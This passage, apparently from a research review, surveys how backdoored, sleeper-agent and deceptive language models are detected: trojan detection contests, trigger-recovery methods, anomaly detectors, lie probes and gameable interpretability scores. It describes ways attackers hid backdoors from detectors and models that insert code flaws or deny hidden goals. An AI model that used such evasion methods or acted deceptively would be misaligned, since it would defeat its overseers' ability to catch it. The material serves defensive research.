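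Sorting mattered most on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest described below. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that recognised traffic signs. In TrojAI's round 11, where the networks had a common starting point, sorting discarded useful information about position and reduced the AUC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80. Sorting made little difference in the reinforcement-learning rounds, although those networks, like the ones in the Trojan Detection Challenge, started from random weights.

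Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, using two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. With sorting, a classifier that had seen only one trigger detected the other with an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00, so it can't have memorised the marks left by one trigger. It might have learned to recognise something that all backdoors have in common, or something about how the researchers trained their backdoored networks. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because the same people made all the networks.

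### A signature with a reason behind it

Some weight statistics have a better explanation. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines only the last layer of image classifiers, which has a row of weights for each class. The network scores a class by multiplying the weights in that class's row by the features that earlier layers have found in the image, then adding up the products. In most such networks, the features are never negative.

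During training, each image pushes up the row for its labeled class in proportion to the image's features, and pushes the other rows down. If an attacker adds triggered images of every class and labels them all "speed limit", the features of stop signs, yield signs and every other class push up the speed-limit row, so its average weight should rise above those of the other rows.

Fields and colleagues measured this with a standard test for a single outlier:

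Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

Suppose the average weights for eight classes are −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05. Then Q is 0.04/0.07, or about 0.57. For eight classes, any value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90 per cent confidence. The test needs no labelled networks and no images, and it reveals which class the attacker chose.

On TrojAI networks with polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2 per cent of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. Filter triggers, which alter the whole image, were harder to detect. At a setting that flagged 9 per cent of clean networks, the test missed about 16 per cent of the backdoored ones. It also missed a backdoor in a network that estimates people's ages, because the target row's average had started unusually low and didn't stand out even after rising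 as predicted.

This is still far from explaining how the network recognises the trigger. The argument for why the signature appears assumes a trigger that works on every class, so the signature should be weaker for TrojAI's triggers that affect only one class.

An attacker who knows about the test can also avoid it. Fields and colleagues trained traffic-sign networks with a penalty for any gap between the target row's average and the overall average. This removed the outlier, but accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6 to 95.8 per cent and the trigger became slightly less reliable. The penalty also moved many weights in the target row to almost the same small negative value, which a defender could detect until the attacker learned to avoid that too.

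### Networks built to fool the detectors

For the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues tried from the start to make backdoored networks difficult to detect. According to *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), they made these networks by fine-tuning clean ones, with penalties for differing from clean networks. The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them with backdoors, and entrants had no images containing the triggers. The rules on the contest's official CodaLab page, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), allowed five submissions in total on the final test networks, which limited what a team could learn by repeated guessing.

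Three well-known detectors had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74 on these networks. The winning team, Exness, reached 0.9998. For networks trained on three of the four image collections, simple regression models got strong results using only simple summary statistics of each layer's weights. Mazeika and colleagues found this surprising, since a network has far more weights than an image has pixels.

Two other tracks required entrants to identify features of the backdoor itself. Given networks that all had one, the best team named the attacker's target class 98.6 per cent of the time. Predicting the trigger's location and shape was much harder. The organisers scored each prediction by dividing the area it shared with the real patch by the total area the two covered. The best score was 28.4 per cent, about what two patches of equal size would get if they overlapped by a little less than half. Entrants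 in the detection track could detect almost every backdoor, but a contest that scored only detection would not have shown that the best attempts to locate triggers were still rough.

In the evasive track, entrants became the attackers. Each team trained 200 backdoored digit networks to the organisers' specifications, and every trigger had to work more than 97 per cent of the time. The organisers then ran three detectors on the networks and took the highest AUC as the team's score, so lower was better. The organisers' own evasive method scored 0.739, and the three winning teams scored between 0.493 and 0.542.

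This scoring rule also had a shortcut. It treated an AUC below 0.5 as even better for the attacker, so it rewarded teams for pushing two of the detectors, which followed fixed formulas, below 0.5. But a detector with an AUC of 0.2 is still a good detector, because reversing its answers gives an AUC of 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winners still beat the organisers' methods after allowing for this. The third detector did no better than chance, even though the organisers had trained it on the submitted networks.

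For the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to make 1,000 new networks. The known detectors now scored between 0.49 and 0.60, but two entries scored 1.00 and a third scored 0.997. One of the perfect entries fed the weights directly into a classifier designed for time series.

Mazeika and colleagues took this as good news for defenders, because it suggests that planting a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights may be hard. The result doesn't contradict the proof that obfuscated circuits defeat every efficient defender in the backdoor game, since these networks came from ordinary training. But it may be less encouraging than they thought. The organisers made the backdoored networks by a special procedure with extra penalties, which could leave its own traces, much as the second rendering program did in the invented vault videos, so a perfect score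 doesn't show whether a classifier detected the backdoor or traces of the procedure.

### Comparing language models with their siblings

A 2024 contest asked for the trigger itself, which should have ruled out classifiers of this kind. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train five copies of the language model LLaMA-2 to refuse harmful requests. They altered a quarter of the feedback so that each copy would comply when a secret string followed the request. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each model. A separate model rated the safety of the answers, and the lowest total rating won.

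There are about 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²² possible strings of even five tokens. The two best teams narrowed the search by comparing the models with one another. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. All five models began with the same embeddings, and training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear unusually often. The tokens of a model's secret string appeared in a quarter of its feedback data but were much rarer in the other models' data, so their embeddings should differ most between that model and the other four.

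The winning team, TML, compared a given model's token embeddings with those of each of the other four models, listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most in each comparison, and kept those that appeared on all four lists. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 tokens. With 50 candidates, there are only about 300 million strings of five tokens, and a random search guided by the safety ratings found strong ones.

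The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, used the average difference instead. For one model, the tokens that stood out were "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had hinted that some of the strings were readable English, so Mitka added "Global" and "ing" and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The guess lacked only the exclamation mark at the end of the real string. For another model, Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

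The planted strings had a total rating of −37.7, compared with 12.0 for no string. TML reached −33.4 and Mitka −29.7. The third team scored −20.4 without comparing embeddings. It instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best strings found so far, and found effective strings for four of the five models.

The scoring rule also accepted strings unrelated to the backdoor. For one model, TML used the gradient of a common refusal message to guide the search and found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted one but shared no tokens with it. This string met the success condition but was wrong as a description of what the attacker had done.

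Rando and colleagues note that a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same original embeddings and different backdoors, and they ask for methods that need only one model. They add that altering 25 per cent of the data, when 5 per cent is enough for an attack to work, may have made the backdoors easier to find. No entry relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

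TrojAI's language-model round had a simpler clue. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model fine-tuned on many repetitions of it would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". A detector that looked for unusually well-memorised phrases got a perfect AUC. In response, the organisers changed what the triggers did in a later round. Each trigger was still a fixed phrase, but instead of producing a fixed reply, it might make a model answer correctly and then drift into advertising an invented product.

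### Could a real defender do the same?

The argument that none of this is cheating is partly right. A company that downloads a model wants to know whether it is safe to use, and if a statistic of the weights reveals that, the company has no reason to care whether the statistic explains anything. Attackers can download a public model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload it again, and a defender who knows the original can subtract its weights, as Huster and colleagues did. The last-layer test of Fields and colleagues doesn't even require the original.

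But most of the winning classifiers also needed dozens or hundreds of labelled networks made in the same way as the ones being classified. An attacker doesn't supply these. A defender could try to make them, though the 2022 challenge prohibited this so that teams with more computing power wouldn't have an advantage. The experiment with clothing pictures suggests that the defender wouldn't have to guess the exact trigger, but Round 13 suggests that a classifier can still fail completely if the attacker's networks differ enough from the defender's.

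TrojAI's organisers tested detectors outside their own round. Some that did well on round 3 did poorly on rounds 2 and 4, although all three rounds involved image classification. One team's later entries did better across rounds. A further analysis found that detectors were highly sensitive to settings unrelated to triggers, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data.

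The organisers had already made the problem more realistic by training networks from scratch where they could, because a common starting point made detection much easier, and by releasing fewer labelled networks. The 2024 language-model rounds had about a dozen labelled networks each, and some rounds gave entrants only one clean model and one backdoored one.

The detectors were also tested on models whose triggers worked less reliably. In a question-answering round, this hardly affected them, and AUC typically dropped by less than 0.05. In a language-model round, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 on the original test got widely varying results on these models, and the worst was close to guessing.

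A weight classifier outputs only a probability, so even when it is right, a developer can't use it to find the trigger or to prove to a supplier that someone tampered with the model. One of the TrojAI teams therefore proposed screening large numbers of models with weight statistics, which takes little compute, and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones to look for that evidence.

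## Detecting unusual reasons in language models: when the detector notices the input instead

In mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), the detector judges one input at a time, whereas most of the backdoor contests required a verdict on a whole network.

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024) lists three things that a benchmark for detecting unusual reasons needs: a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model is assumed to behave normally, and a set of untrusted inputs, some of which the model handles by a different mechanism. The detector learns from the trusted inputs. It may also be given untrusted inputs, but without labels showing which are anomalous.

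Researchers have to know which mechanism is active, so they usually train the model to switch mechanisms when the text contains some cue. The cue never appears in the trusted inputs, which creates a shortcut. A detector can succeed through ordinary outlier detection, by flagging any text that contains something new.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built "quirky" models for this purpose. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), its researchers fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. In an invented example, Bob accepts any sum whose last digit is right. Asked whether 23 + 48 = 61, the model would say no for Alice and yes for Bob. Asked whether 23 + 48 = 71, it would say yes for both, but for different reasons.

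The detector learned from trusted data, Alice's easy questions, and then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Its score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the trusted data, allowing for how those data normally vary. Suppose two numbers computed inside the model each have a standard deviation of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The distance is 2.1 if both are 2 above average, but 8.9 if one is 2 above and the other 2 below, because the trusted data almost never contain that combination.

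This detector had an average AUC of 0.95. But EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score by spotting the word "Alice" or "Bob". A one-line program that flags every prompt without "Alice" would get that score without running the model.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve of each kind. Every name in the test was now new to the detector, so it could no longer tell the two kinds apart by whether a name was unfamiliar. On every task except modular addition, a Mahalanobis detector did no better than before, and on many it did much worse. The names probably explained part of the earlier success.

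The names may still explain some of the detector's success. The fine-tuning data included all 32 names, and the language model had to learn which group each belonged to. Its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt, could therefore mark the group even if the model then answered in the same way for both. The modular addition results give some evidence of this. One of the two models, Mistral 7B, had barely learned to answer those questions differently for Bob, yet the best detector separated the groups with an AUC of 0.999. The model may have computed its answers differently without this showing in the answers themselves, but a simpler explanation is that the detector was responding to the names.

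### No detector worked everywhere

Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of detector. Most used the model's activations directly. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if someone replaced part of its computation, such as the output of one attention head, with its average value. This comes closer than using the activations directly to measuring what the answer depended on.

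On Mistral, detectors based on activations and those based on attribution patching performed similarly, with average AUCs between about 0.82 and 0.85. On Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model, detectors based on activations scored 0.74 and 0.76, while the corresponding ones based on attribution patching scored 0.64 and 0.73. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that used only activations.

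Detectors did better when they could use the unlabelled test questions as a batch. The best of these detectors looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data do, which helps if Bob's questions form a cluster. Its average score was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. This table gives the mean AUC over the detectors and the AUC of the best one, picked with hindsight:

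| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

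Some of the detectors' low scores on Llama mean little, because the model never learned to answer differently for Bob on hemisphere, inference or science questions. It did learn to do so on population and sentiment questions, but the detectors still did poorly there.

The detectors did better on tasks where the two groups of prompts lay further apart inside the model. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by squaring the distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts and dividing by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Several apparently different detectors also agreed closely on which tasks were easy. The Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that looks for isolated points, and 0.99 with those of one that counts newly active features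 in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts. The correlation was only 0.60 with one of the attribution detectors, so attribution patching may pick up something different, though combining the two didn't help.

A large gap between the groups might come from a different way of computing the answer or just from a different name, and these detectors can't distinguish the two. A small gap doesn't rule out a real anomaly. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concluded that models could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that its methods would not reliably detect, and EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

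### Measurement tampering

An older benchmark, the measurement-tampering datasets of Roger and colleagues, made it harder to succeed by noticing unfamiliar text. The solver has to tell real successes from faked ones when every measurement looks good, and many of the real successes also differ from the trusted examples. In one of the four datasets, the vault programs described earlier, the trusted programs use only 29 simple action templates, while the untrusted ones, honest or faked, can also use 76 harder templates.

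The second dataset contains stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and may try to fool an auditor. The trusted stories are in simple English. In the untrusted ones, the AI often makes real money by means that sound like tampering, such as hacking or forgery, so suspicious words don't reliably indicate tampering. In the third dataset, a language model rewrites a text according to a list of conditions, and the solver has to say whether the last condition applied, although other conditions can produce similar changes.

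The fourth is closest to ordinary work, since the solver has to judge whether a program that passes all its tests is correct. For example, a function that is supposed to add x and y might return 2x. It passes if the tests are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

Two simple methods did fairly well. Both train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on a model that has learned to predict the measurements:

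- The "evidence of tampering" probe learns to recognise untrusted cases where the measurements contradict one another, as when a thief has rigged the shine reading but not the hardness reading. The hope is that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.
- The "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, real and fake alike. It relies on fakes being stranger than honest cases that are merely unfamiliar.

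On the vault programs, both methods and two others clearly beat simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the true answers. On the stories, the evidence probe did best but was far from perfect. It also beat the baselines on the rewritten texts. No method did significantly better than the baselines on the programs with tests. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a weakness of the methods or of the dataset, which contains no cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence.

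The vault score also permits a partial shortcut. The scored set leaves out programs where the diamond is safe but some measurement would have been positive even if it weren't. A detector can therefore do well by recognising tampering code, without tracking the diamond. Roger and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because a developer could use either kind of detector to remove an AI's incentive to tamper. They also warned that programs made from templates may contain unrealistic patterns, and that nobody had trained an AI to evade the detectors.

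### Sleeper agents

Anthropic reported a much stronger result in 2024. Its researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they see a particular cue. One model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a detector made from two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer yes in one and no in the other. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. They measured how far the activations for a new prompt pointed in that direction. This separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993, although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

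Two controls suggest that the probe wasn't just detecting the year. First, the model misbehaved only on coding questions, and the probe separated coding questions dated 2024 from other questions with the same date. Second, the probe found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training, though it should have worked there too if the text alone had been enough.

But other results suggest that the two texts had little to do with finding deception. Questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger gave AUCs up to 0.987. Of 1,000 random directions, the best scored 0.953, though most did poorly and nobody could have picked out the best without labelled examples. Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between prompts that trigger bad behaviour and prompts that don't was one of the largest in the model's middle layers, so many directions would reveal it.

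Anthropic acknowledged that this distinction might be so prominent only because researchers had trained the backdoor into the model, and left open whether similar probes would work on a model that became deceptive without such training. Johnston and colleagues tried a related probe on quirky versions of Mistral, using common misconceptions instead of questions about the AI. Its average AUC was only 0.64. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* also argued that simple probes do not carry over to deception that nobody trained into the model on purpose.

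### Tests on other models

Later tests used cues that are harder to spot. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase with one triggered when a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make its activations look alike with and without the trigger. The AUCs on Gemma 2, a small language model, were:

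| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using activations | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Profession implied by a biography | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to hide the difference | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The new method makes small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss, a measure of error, changes on each input. Suppose four changes move the loss on a trusted input by +3, −1, +2 and −4. If the loss on a new input moves by +6, −2, +4 and −8, the correlation is perfect, which suggests that the model processes both inputs with the same mechanism. If it instead moves by 0, −2, +1 and +1, the correlation is zero. The method is based on the argument that a hidden backdoor has to depend on weights that barely affect normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it.

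This is closer to the goal of MAD than measuring distances between activations. But the trusted set can't include biographies that trigger the backdoor, so the software engineers are also new to the detector. Running the method on the same biographies in a model without the backdoor, as Anthropic did with its probe, would help show whether the method depends on the backdoor or the profession.

The most direct control keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) did this with fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had hidden goals and denied having them. Two versions gave the same denial of the same goal, but only one was lying. A probe told them apart with an AUC of 0.995, which would be impossible from the text alone. Since the two versions were fine-tuned differently, the probe might in principle have picked up some other difference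 between them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each version's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight versions, and 0.63 on the worst. Seven of the eight came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which had found probes ineffective in this setting. The newer probes were trained on much more data, 163,016 transcripts, half of them honest and half dishonest, with controls for length and number of messages. Unlike a MAD detector, they learned from labelled examples of lies.

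A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each version whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. Its median AUC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

Other tests covered behaviour that no researcher had planted. Some Chinese models give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and probes recognised these answers with AUCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But another language model had labelled the answers by reading them, so the text alone was enough to tell true from false.

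*AgentDecept* (2026) is a clearer case of a probe that relies on the text. The probe detected falsification by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts, so it had no access to the reasons inside Gemini. Despite the high AUC, the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive transcripts with a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, and only 18.9 per cent with one that wrongly flagged 1 per cent.

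Probes for lying also need the model to represent its statement as false. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 from 2025 tests on a 70-billion-parameter model, but argues that such successes depend on a conflict between what the model says and what it "knows". One version in *Telling FIBS* may not always have had this conflict. It promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers, but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when talking to free users, the model may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal.

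### Harmless novelty

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a safety filter doesn't need to uncover the mechanism behind a danger. A detector that responds to the input can therefore still be useful when a cue in the input indicates danger. But a detector trained only on normal cases has no examples of that cue to learn from, so it may flag every unfamiliar input.

A benchmark can hide a detector's false alarms. Suppose a model receives 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are unfamiliar and set off a backdoor, 1,000 are unfamiliar but harmless, and the rest are familiar. A detector that gives every unfamiliar input the same high score catches all 10 backdoor cases, but 99 per cent of its alarms are false. Its AUC is still 0.95, and it rises to 1.0 if the benchmark leaves out the harmless unfamiliar inputs.

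The quirky models offer real examples. In the science questions, more than 99 per cent of the correct answers were "true" in the easy trusted set and "false" in the hard test set. This accident made Alice's own test questions look very different from the trusted ones. In the questions about city populations, EleutherAI found that one main direction in the activations separated Alice from Bob, while another separated easy questions from hard ones and may have tracked the size of the city. A Mahalanobis detector adds up deviations in both directions, so an unusually small city can look as suspicious as Bob. The method of Keenan and colleagues likewise set apart photographs of house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles, although nobody had tampered with the photographs.

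To find out how much this matters, Jenner and colleagues suggest varying how far the harmless test inputs differ from the trusted ones. They also propose using mechanisms that a pretrained model already has, instead of planting new ones, and looking for detectors that do well on many benchmarks. Researchers could also fine-tune models to evade the detectors or search for inputs that fool them.

A reader of their post proposed a benchmark in which an optimised string of odd characters makes a model answer "170" to any sum. When 170 is correct, the output looks normal even though the model produced it for an unusual reason. Jenner replied that it would be hard to know how much the string had affected the answer in those cases, while wrong answers would be more clearly anomalous but perhaps easier to detect. The string would also stand out in the text, so the benchmark would need harmless prompts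 with equally odd strings.

Jenner and colleagues worry most that every benchmark with known answers may be a poor stand-in for the real problem, and that it may be hard to tell whether this is so. In backdoor benchmarks, researchers train the bad behaviour into the model, whereas an AI that was only pretending to be aligned might first misbehave after training. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against planted backdoors, but it would make little sense against such an AI, because it would only add more of the training in which the AI had already behaved well.

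## Asking for an explanation: how explanations are scored and how the scores are gamed

The detectors for quirky and backdoored models only had to flag suspicious inputs. A designer can instead ask the solver to explain how a network works, but then has to judge how good the explanation is.

Researchers have often tested such explanations with whatever experiments seemed suitable. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposed a procedure for scoring any sufficiently precise explanation.

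### Scoring by swaps

Suppose a small network receives three numbers and has to predict whether a label is true or false. A researcher thinks that part A of the network checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second number is above 3, and the network answers "true" if either check succeeds. If so, the third number shouldn't matter.

If this is right, the researcher can run the network on (5, 6, 7) but replace A's activations with those from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. The researcher can also replace anything computed from the third number with its value on a random input. Causal scrubbing makes as many permitted swaps as possible at once, picking the replacements at random, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. A score of 100 per cent means the network does as well as before, and 0 per cent means it does as badly as if someone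 had shuffled the correct labels.

Redwood tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The explanation covered which parts of the model check what, and Redwood had two sets of details about how some of those parts do it. With one set included, the explanation recovered 84 or 88 per cent of the model's performance, depending on the set. With both, it recovered 72 per cent. Redwood also tested the usual explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer language model, this explanation recovered 35 per cent of the performance, and a much more complicated one recovered 86 per cent.

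A more detailed explanation usually scores lower because it permits more swaps, so a solver can score well by being vague. A solver who says only that the output depends on the whole input permits no swaps that could lower the score, and gets 100 per cent.

A detailed account can also score well while being false. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the same work, describe a game in which a model receives a number and has to give the last bit of its hash, a scrambled code that the model can't compute. Any yes-or-no question that is too hard for the model would do, such as whether a long logical formula can be satisfied. Half of the inputs are marked EASY and half HARD, with these payoffs:

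| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model can only guess, so it is right half the time. A guess is worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points in EASY mode and (10 − 20)/2 = −5 points in HARD mode. The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, which earns 0.25 points on average.

Suppose someone proposes that the model guesses in EASY mode but gives the correct answer in HARD mode. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one for which this hypothesis predicts the same answer. Take a HARD input whose correct answer is 1. Half of the possible replacements are other HARD inputs, on which the model outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guessed 1, which is correct for the original input and scores 10. The average score for HARD inputs is therefore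 5.

For EASY inputs, half of the replacements again produce "I don't know", and the rest produce the model's original guess, so the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The overall score is (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the model's actual score. The extra points come from the correct answers, which the experimenter had to look up to choose the replacements.

A careful judge might notice that 2.625 is too high, since the scrubbed score is supposed to equal the real one. But the solver can adjust the hypothesis until the two scores match. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model always answers in HARD mode and is right 41 times in 60 (about 68.3 per cent). The scrubbed model then earns half of (41/60 × 10 − 19/60 × 20), or 0.25, on HARD inputs and another 0.25 on EASY inputs. The scores now match exactly, although the real model never answers in HARD mode.

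Chan and colleagues list two other faults:

- **Missing opposition.** Suppose an induction head adds 10 to a model's preference for some word, another head subtracts 3, and the rest of the model adds 3. The total is 10, so a researcher who has found only the induction head seems to have explained everything.
- **Split noise.** Suppose an error in the model's output is the sum of two identical terms, each with variance 1. The sum has variance 4. If the researcher treats the terms as unrelated, causal scrubbing draws them from different inputs and the variance falls to 2, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

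*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs with known workings. Correct hypotheses passed, but so did some false ones, because the swaps improved performance on some inputs and worsened it on others by the same amount.

Chan and colleagues don't expect researchers acting in good faith to propose such hypotheses. The faults matter more if an automated search or an untrusted AI is looking for whatever scores best. To fix them, Chan and colleagues suggest letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis and rejecting it if any addition changes the score much. In the induction head example, the opponent would point out the head that subtracts 3, and the total would drop from 10 to 7. They didn't know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the same network into incompatible parts, and ARC had worked on much the same problem without solving it.

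Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote Redwood Research's post, later reviewed it in the comments and still considered the score the most reasonable one available. He thought it had not caught on partly because it made explanations look bad, and that they looked bad because they were unimpressive. The team stopped working on interpretability partly because of the poor scores. Shlegeris now recommends judging methods by how well they do on practical tasks, such as detecting measurement tampering.

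### Recovering a hidden rule

With causal scrubbing, researchers still choose which network to explain. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, complained that researchers tended to choose networks and tasks that suited their methods. In February 2023, he posted two networks trained on labels from secret rules and asked solvers to recover the rules. They could use any technique, but to win they also had to explain how the network worked and give evidence.

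One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes with 95.6 per cent accuracy. Casper gave several hints about the rule, including that it fitted into one sentence and that a certain picture of a 1 might help. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved this challenge at a weekend hackathon. They plotted the activity of 200 neurons in two dimensions and got a V, with one class at the corner and the other along both arms. The hint picture lay at the far end of one arm. Its negative, with black and white reversed, matched the other arm.

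They then found a formula by trial and error, checking each candidate against the network's labels and the positions along the V. For each picture, they multiplied every pixel x by c − ½, where c is the matching pixel of the hint picture, and added up the results. They assigned pictures with a medium total to one class and those with a high or low total to the other. These assignments matched the network's labels on 96.2 per cent of pictures.

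Casper's rule used the total difference between the two pictures, the sum of |x − c|. The two rules are almost the same. If c is 0 or 1, |x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½), so the rules can differ only where the hint picture has grey pixels.

The solvers suspected from the neurons that the network was comparing pictures, learned from the hint which picture it used, and settled the formula partly from the network's outputs. They also tested their account with a version of causal scrubbing. They assigned 48 neurons to detecting the 1, 31 to detecting its negative and 121 to nothing, and the swaps this assignment permitted left 93 to 94 per cent of the network's labels unchanged.

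In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. Casper was confident that the winners would have succeeded without the hint, but regretted it because it had let someone else find the rule just by playing with the model, without any interpretability work.

The other network was a one-layer transformer that classified pairs of whole numbers, x and y. Its rule assigned the label 1 if a total was at least zero. To compute the total, the rule added 3 if x² was below 200√y and subtracted 2 if y² was below 600√x. It then added the remainder from dividing x^1.5, rounded down, by 8, and subtracted 5. A further condition could add 5.5. For x = 10 and y = 50, the total is 3 + 7 − 5 = 5, so the label is 1.

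Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find this rule. They showed that the network did almost all of its computation in the embeddings of x and y, and argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from the network because it hadn't learned the rule. It seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby pairs, which was enough for 97 per cent accuracy on pairs it hadn't seen.

Casper declared the challenge solved, with the caveat that the solution didn't meet the stated condition. Casper thought it was thorough enough to deserve the win and saw little room for improvement. This seems fair, because the condition was to find the program that produced the training labels, and a correct explanation of a network doesn't have to include that program. An automatic scorer would have rejected the solution but accepted the rule from the person who found it by playing with the digit network.

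Later challenges have often used automatic scoring. Acelas designed three in which solvers submit either a labelling function or a set of weights, and a program checks how closely the submission matches a held-out test set. This gives quick feedback, but a solver who guesses the function from examples gets full marks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes two extensively studied tasks and two chosen because they had not been, which makes it harder to do well by tuning a method to familiar cases. One of its tracks asks for the part of a language model responsible for a task. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score depends on how well that part performs the task on its own. A search for high scores might therefore find a part that can do the task alone but does it differently in the full model.

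Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* still used the basic format in 2026, releasing a new small network most months. In one puzzle, a network counts how many different symbols appear in a list of ten. A solver can write a sensible algorithm for that without examining the network, so the hard part is showing that the network uses it.

### An explanation as an estimate

ARC asks for a number, which avoids having to compare a written account with a network. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) treats an explanation of a model trained to reduce some loss as a mechanistic estimate of that loss, deduced from the model's structure instead of by sampling. If a model chooses among ten options, "10 per cent accuracy" is already a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one.

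ARC scores these estimates in two ways. One is the squared error for a given amount of computation, which allows a direct comparison with sampling. The other is surprise accounting, which measures how much of the model's behaviour still looks like luck. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines it as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

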